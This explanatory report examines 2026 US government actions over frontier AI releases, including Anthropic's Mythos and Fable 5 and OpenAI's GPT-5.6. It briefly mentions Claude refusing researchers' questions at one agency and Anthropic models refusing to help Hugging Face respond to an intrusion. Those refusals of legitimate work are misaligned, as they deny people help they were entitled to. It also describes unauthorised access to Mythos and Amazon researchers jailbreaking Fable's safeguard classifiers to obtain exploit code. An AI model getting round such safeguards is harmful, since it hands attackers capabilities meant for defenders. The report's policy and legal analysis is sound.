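- **Computing power.** One of those people said that some White House officials also feared Anthropic could not serve so many more users without slowing the government's own work. Bloomberg repeated this reason but credited it to the Journal, so it adds no second source.

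The only comment from the White House was general. An unnamed official told the Journal that the administration was balancing innovation and security.

The shortage of computing power was plausible, since the extra capacity Anthropic had secured through deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to come online. But the Journal noted that AI companies can prioritise some customers, so Anthropic could in principle have put government requests first and still added partners. CISA's late access also suggests that capacity was not the only limit on the government's use of Mythos. DiMolfetta reported that even after CISA got the model, it had no clear guidance from the White House.

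The administration's bad relationship with Anthropic may have contributed to the objection, though nobody quoted in either report gave it as a reason. The administration had tried to cut ties with the company after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two sides were in court. Officials had also criticised the company for its links to organisations that donate to liberal causes and for employing former Biden officials. The Journal described the talks over Mythos partly as an attempt to repair the relationship.

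### What the unauthorised access shows

Officials had recent evidence for their security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had accessed the model on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

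Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. To gain access, the group guessed where the model was located online, using details about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The members reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems.

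If the account is right, Anthropic lost control of who was using Mythos on the first day, when the fewest organisations had access. Each new organisation adds accounts, staff and contractors through which outsiders could get in. But the reported access came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so keeping 70 more organisations off the list would not have prevented it. The incident was a stronger reason to fix Anthropic's controls before adding any organisation than to keep the list at 50.

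### The expansion in June

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. The White House had opposed adding half as many. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new partners came from more than 15 countries and included many in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had covered poorly.

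Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic did not name the new partners, but a spokesperson told Dastin (2026) that they included government organisations.

Anthropic says it expanded the list after working closely for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not mention the April objection or explain how the two sides had settled it. They may have agreed on tighter security, Anthropic may have found more computing power, or officials may have dropped their objection. Outsiders can see only that the list grew much longer after a delay of about five weeks.

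By 1 December Anthropic had widened access further by opening a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to American public-sector security teams that pass its Cyber Verification Program and meet some other conditions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI has confirmed that officials shaped this release. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had then asked it to begin with a limited preview for a few trusted partners.

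Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said that the request came from ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That comparison is consistent with OpenAI's own results, which it described as showing that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. OpenAI also judged that Sol fell short of its "Critical" level, because the model had found parts of an exploit for the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete one.

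Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Axios reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over which companies got early access. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved around 20 companies. It adds that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also describe customers whom the government had cleared, but they report that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. That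 feedback could have been a veto or advice that OpenAI was free to ignore. None of these accounts names a company that officials rejected.

OpenAI also said that it chose a phased release partly because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. Outside experts were to keep trying to break the safeguards during the preview. OpenAI might therefore have staged the launch in some form without being asked. It objected to the government's part in the process, saying this should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

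The White House cleared OpenAI's wider launch of the model after technical tests and talks with the company, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Why an informal objection works

As with the voluntary review, a developer can legally refuse, but it has to consider what officials could do next and what it would lose by arguing.

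Earlier in June the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic, which then withdrew two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In late June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*). OpenAI was deciding how to respond to the government while its main competitor faced these restrictions, and the commerce secretary took part in the talks.

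The threat of an export order explains less of what Anthropic did in April, when the department had not yet used it. But Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and trying to improve its relations with the White House. It also risked serious blame if it added the 70 organisations against official advice and one of them leaked the model.

Complying is also often quicker. Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, according to a person who spoke to The Information. A lawsuit would almost certainly have taken more than 13 days, and competitors would have kept releasing models in the meantime.

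An agreement is also harder to challenge than a written order. A company can dispute an agency's authority to issue an order, or its reasons for issuing it. When OpenAI describes its own decision as voluntary, a customer left off the list has no obvious government decision to appeal.

### Should officials help to choose?

Officials sometimes know things that a developer cannot find out, such as that a foreign intelligence service is already inside the network of an organisation being considered for access, or that attackers are preparing to hit a particular sector. If officials cannot reveal how they know this, warning the developer privately may be the only practical way to use the information. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports a related argument that a staged release gives American intelligence agencies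 time to identify threats before hostile governments get the technology.

Officials may also know more about which infrastructure matters most. Anthropic's first list was strong on large technology companies but weak on water and power. The June list, which Anthropic drew up after talking to the government, was more balanced, though the company doesn't say who suggested the new sectors.

Developers also have commercial interests that keep them from judging neutrally who should get early access. Amazon, Google and Broadcom were launch partners in Glasswing and were also supplying Anthropic with computing power, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in pleasing them. There were also good reasons to include them, since flaws in their products could affect a great many people. Forlini reports that OpenAI likewise regards selling cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

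Critics fear that officials will use this influence to reward friends. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complains that the informal system lacks transparency, consistent rules and firm limits on state power. There is no publicly proven case of officials excluding an organisation for political reasons, but most partners are unnamed and refusals are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to spot one. The administration's complaints about Anthropic's political connections make the worry reasonable.

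Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI have described in general terms what they look for, but TechSpot found it unclear how the government decided which companies were eligible for GPT-5.6.

Short lists of organisations with early access hurt smaller defenders most, whoever draws them up. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 partners in June were at most about one in a thousand of them. Some of the benefit reaches the rest indirectly, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the patch gets the fix. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a programme that lets approved security vendors use GPT-5.5's cyber features in the products they sell. OpenAI is also part-funding Patch the Planet,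 which helps open-source maintainers deal with the flaws that AI tools find.

These routes do little for an organisation with an urgent problem in its own systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused to help. Hugging Face said this forced it to use an open-weight Chinese model, according to Forlini.

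Classified knowledge can justify objecting to a particular candidate. It is a weaker reason to cap the whole list, because officials are unlikely to hold secret evidence against 70 organisations at once. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, the five-week delay used up between a tenth and a fifth of the new partners' head start. The delay was worth it if Anthropic used the time to close the kind of gap that had let the forum users in, but neither the company nor the White House has said whether it did.

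## The export control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it withdrew the order on 30 June. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) that no government had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

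### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks most cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore be able to use the hacking capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

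A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But relations were already tense. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had first threatened export controls around the start of June. The White House said it had learned that Anthropic had made Mythos available to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

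On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person who said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so the warning appeared to go against its financial interest. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

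On Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials say Amodei asked for more time and information but would not promise to withdraw Fable. People close to Anthropic, however, say the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

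Both accounts may be partly right. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30 p.m., and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not reach Anthropic until 5:21 p.m., so there was time for further talks. But if officials did open with a deadline, their request was less voluntary than they later suggested.

The letter required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why the restrictions were necessary. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

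The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

### What officials feared

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest early explanation in a post on X the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

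Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

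*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The evidence for the China concern is thin, but a fear that the model was leaking to China would explain two features of the order better than the jailbreak does. An American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one, so a ban on foreigners was an odd response to weak safeguards. The order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, so its users had no need to bypass Fable's. Alternatively, officials may have wanted the models offline quickly and used export law, which deals with foreigners, because it was the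 most readily available legal tool.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the company would have avoided the order if it had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he refused to take the model down.

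Some observers suspected the order was revenge, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the company was challenging the designation in court. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof he was right to cut ties with the company. He also cites reports that the government did not plan to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model had passed the threshold set by Mythos. The quick settlement makes revenge less likely as the main motive, though the hostility may have made officials more inclined to believe the worst.

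The department gave a more formal account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, the department's testing body, was responsible for such assessments. Less than a day passed between Amazon's Thursday evening call and Lutnick's letter, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding was very quick, although officials had also tested the model before its launch.

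### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had never claimed that Fable's safeguards were unbreakable. It argued that Amazon's method unlocked very little.

Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets Fable to answer a request within that margin. A more serious one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

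The company then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models when Fable went offline.

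Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. The Decoder reports that she called the order "an own goal against us" on LinkedIn.

This reply has some weaknesses. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose the outside expert. The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a determined attacker might have got more from the same method. In its 12 June statement, the company mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June.

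CAISI's view supports Anthropic's position. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, and its praise covered the safeguards that had supposedly failed. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the bypass was minor. Officials had a better case for a short pause while they checked, since they could not know on Friday afternoon how widely the method would work. That uncertainty would have justified suspending Fable for some days, but it was a poor reason to cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5.

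### How the department lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction.

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under export control.

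The department released the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted filters. The annex also gave the government more power than it had in April, when it objected to a longer list of Mythos partners. Anthropic could lawfully have ignored that objection, but it would have risked penalties by supplying a foreign person outside the annex without a licence.

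On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, says that he acted after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including that it would detect and address security problems proactively. Anthropic set out its own commitments the same day:

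- It will give designated officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards so that the government can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
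- It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell what the department obtained through the order. The most concrete change was a new classifier, which blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the restored model more restricted in coding and in basic biology. If Anthropic's assessment of the bypass is right, those users were restricted by a filter against something that other models would do anyway.

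Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations but said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, but officials still had a say in who got the model.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the supply of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

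BIS usually publishes a list of items that need a licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the act, the department may set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the regulations, BIS may require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

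The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Lutnick's letter applied equally to Canada, Britain and China. The firm calls it unprecedented to use the section for a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person.

The department may also have skipped a required procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, four House members asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as licence applications do. That may be a sufficient answer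 for the part of the order that rests on the regulations, but it is a weaker one for the part that rests on section 4817, which has its own procedure.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had dealt with AI models more directly. It put the weights of some models on the control list and capped chip exports to many countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and according to Mayer Brown it adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Thirteen months later the Trump administration restricted two models under general powers, without a published rule on which models those powers covered. The AI Diffusion Rule would have been an awkward basis for the order anyway, because its model controls applied to weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

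### Is using a hosted model an export?

Sending a disk of model weights to another country is an export in the ordinary sense. The regulations also cover deemed exports, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Foreign persons include people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States.

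How export controls apply to a hosted model depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities, including the model's weights and its answers. The weights fit most easily because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would affect only the foreign staff who handle them at Anthropic. The answers could also count, because the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. A detailed exploit might qualify, but most of what people ask of Fable is closer to a contract summary, which would not.

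The remaining possibility is that access to the running model is itself an export. Lutnick's order depended on this theory, since it named the models and blocked every use of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the theory is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" that reveals the technology, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer does not see the weights or the code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

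BIS's past positions are another problem for the department. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software as long as the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, though legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

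The best argument for the department is that enough access to a model can transfer some of its abilities without the weights ever moving. In a process called distillation, someone asks the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

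Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believe foreigners may obtain dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the supply and argue about the technical merits later. This is a good reason to act quickly when the law applies, but it does not settle whether the law covers a customer who only exchanges text with the model.

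Anthropic's better argument was that customers never receive Fable when they use it. The company might also have argued that Fable was exempt because the regulations exclude widely disseminated software. But the two arguments would have been hard to combine, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could offer another legal basis. The Treasury Department runs sanctions under the act, and its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. However, the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein calls the export control theory plausible on its face, but thinks Congress would need to create a proper framework if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off.

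### An American company with a mixed workforce

Suppose a company in Ohio makes scheduling software for hospitals. Its engineers send code to Fable 5 for review through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. All requests go through a single company account. The table shows how the June order would apply to five employees, depending on who is right about remote access.

| Employee | Foreign person? | If access is an export | If BIS's older view of remote software holds |
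|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | No licence | No licence |
| Indian citizen in Ohio, permanent US resident | No | No licence | No licence |
| Brazilian citizen in Ohio on a work visa | Yes | Licence needed: deemed export to Brazil | No licence |
| Canadian citizen in Toronto | Yes | Licence needed: export to Canada | No licence |
| US citizen working from Lisbon | No | Licence probably needed, because the letter covered "any destination worldwide" | No licence |

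Anthropic described the order as applying to any "foreign national", and some reports said that only US citizens could keep access. Either description might lead the company to cut off its Indian engineer, even though the legal definition does not cover that engineer. The American in Lisbon could easily assume, wrongly, that a US passport was enough to keep access.

The letter made Anthropic responsible for getting a licence, but Anthropic sees only that a request came from the company's account and can't tell which engineer typed it. Anthropic could ask the company to block its Brazilian and Canadian staff and confirm that it had done so. Given time, that might work for a few hundred business customers, but it would not work overnight for millions of individual users with no employer to vouch for them.

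Automated tools make the question harder. The company's server might send all new code to Fable each night and post the results on an internal page. The Brazilian engineer would read the model's answers in the morning, although no foreign person had contacted the model. National Law Review warns that indirect use of this kind may also be a deemed export. If the government controls access to the model, the company could argue that only its American server had access, but if the government controls the model's answers, each foreign person who reads them may count as a recipient. A company might not know that it was using Fable, because some software switches automatically to a supplier's newest model.

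The letter of 26 June would have helped this company only if the annex listed its name. In that case, its Brazilian and Canadian employees could use Mythos 5, as could its American ones. It would be less clear whether a Canadian contractor doing the same job could use it, because the exemption referred only to employees.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had much the same problem because some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It sued the federal government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

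### A licence requirement ten days after the executive order

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3(c) of the order states that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The letter is legally compatible with the order because section 3(c) limits only section 3, and Lutnick relied on the 2018 act and its regulations.

The letter in effect did much of what section 3(c) seemed to rule out. Anthropic had launched both models without asking permission, so the government was recalling a product rather than clearing one in advance. But from that evening the company needed official approval to put either model back on the world market. An administration official also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary review.

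The executive order's voluntary review carries no penalty for developers that skip it, but in July Kessler made explicit that export controls could serve as one. Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that any developer that ignored the order's process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

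Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, however. It had told officials about the launch and let the government test Fable's safeguards beforehand, which is most of what the executive order calls for developers to do. Weeks of testing by several organisations had missed the bypass, so a further 30-day review might have missed it too. Officials might argue that a proper review would have caught it before anyone outside had the model, and that the framework for such reviews did not yet exist. Even so, the executive order does not guarantee that the government won't restrict a model by letter after reviewing it.

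### What other developers can expect

The department withdrew the controls without giving up its legal theory. Legion's lawsuit was a week old by then, and courts have limited power to review export decisions. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to comply before a court could rule on whether the letter was lawful.

The theory's scope is uncertain. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, any company that sells AI services over the internet could need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign staff who maintain its systems. On a narrower reading, BIS wanted only to stop models from helping with cyberattacks. The firm suggests that BIS could reduce the confusion by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a control on models that have them. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think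 more regulation "equates to more national security".

The order puts commercial pressure on AI companies even if its legal basis is weak. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public shortly before the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) notes that the risk of another shutdown could hang over the sale. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the events told Axios. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that officials had requested.

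The administration also has reasons not to issue such orders often. Since July 2025 it has been promoting packages of American chips, software and models to allied countries. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) discusses this programme alongside the order. Customers abroad have less reason to buy such a package if Washington can cut off access to the model in an afternoon. The order even cut off UK AISI's access to the two models while the institute was testing them.

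A developer still cannot know how bad a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because other models gave the same help. The government does not have to use the scale, and if it does, someone will still have to decide what score justifies a recall.

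## Federal agencies as users of the models they restrict

The US government tests frontier models, restricts access to them and uses them, so its agencies can want opposite things from the same company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the company's new cyber model. In June parts of the NSA lost access to the next version, probably because of the Commerce Department's export control order.

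### Anthropic's two limits on military use

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and, from March 2025, also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

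Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026 these terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model that was already running on the Pentagon's systems.

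In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

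Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had written after the announcement. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

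### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The California case concerned section 3252 of the military procurement code. The case in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
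| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the Pentagon | In force; request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that section 3252, which Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by hostile parties, did not apply to Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It had also stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper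 with a future version.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the argument about future versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that FASCSA "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found no sign that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

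Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as covering deception and subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both cases rest on the same facts and record. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public statements led to the designation, while Katsas concluded that its refusal of a contract term did. Lin's view better explains Hegseth's and Trump's angry posts and the friendly email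 of 4 March. The timing fits either view, because Amodei's refusal was also a public statement.

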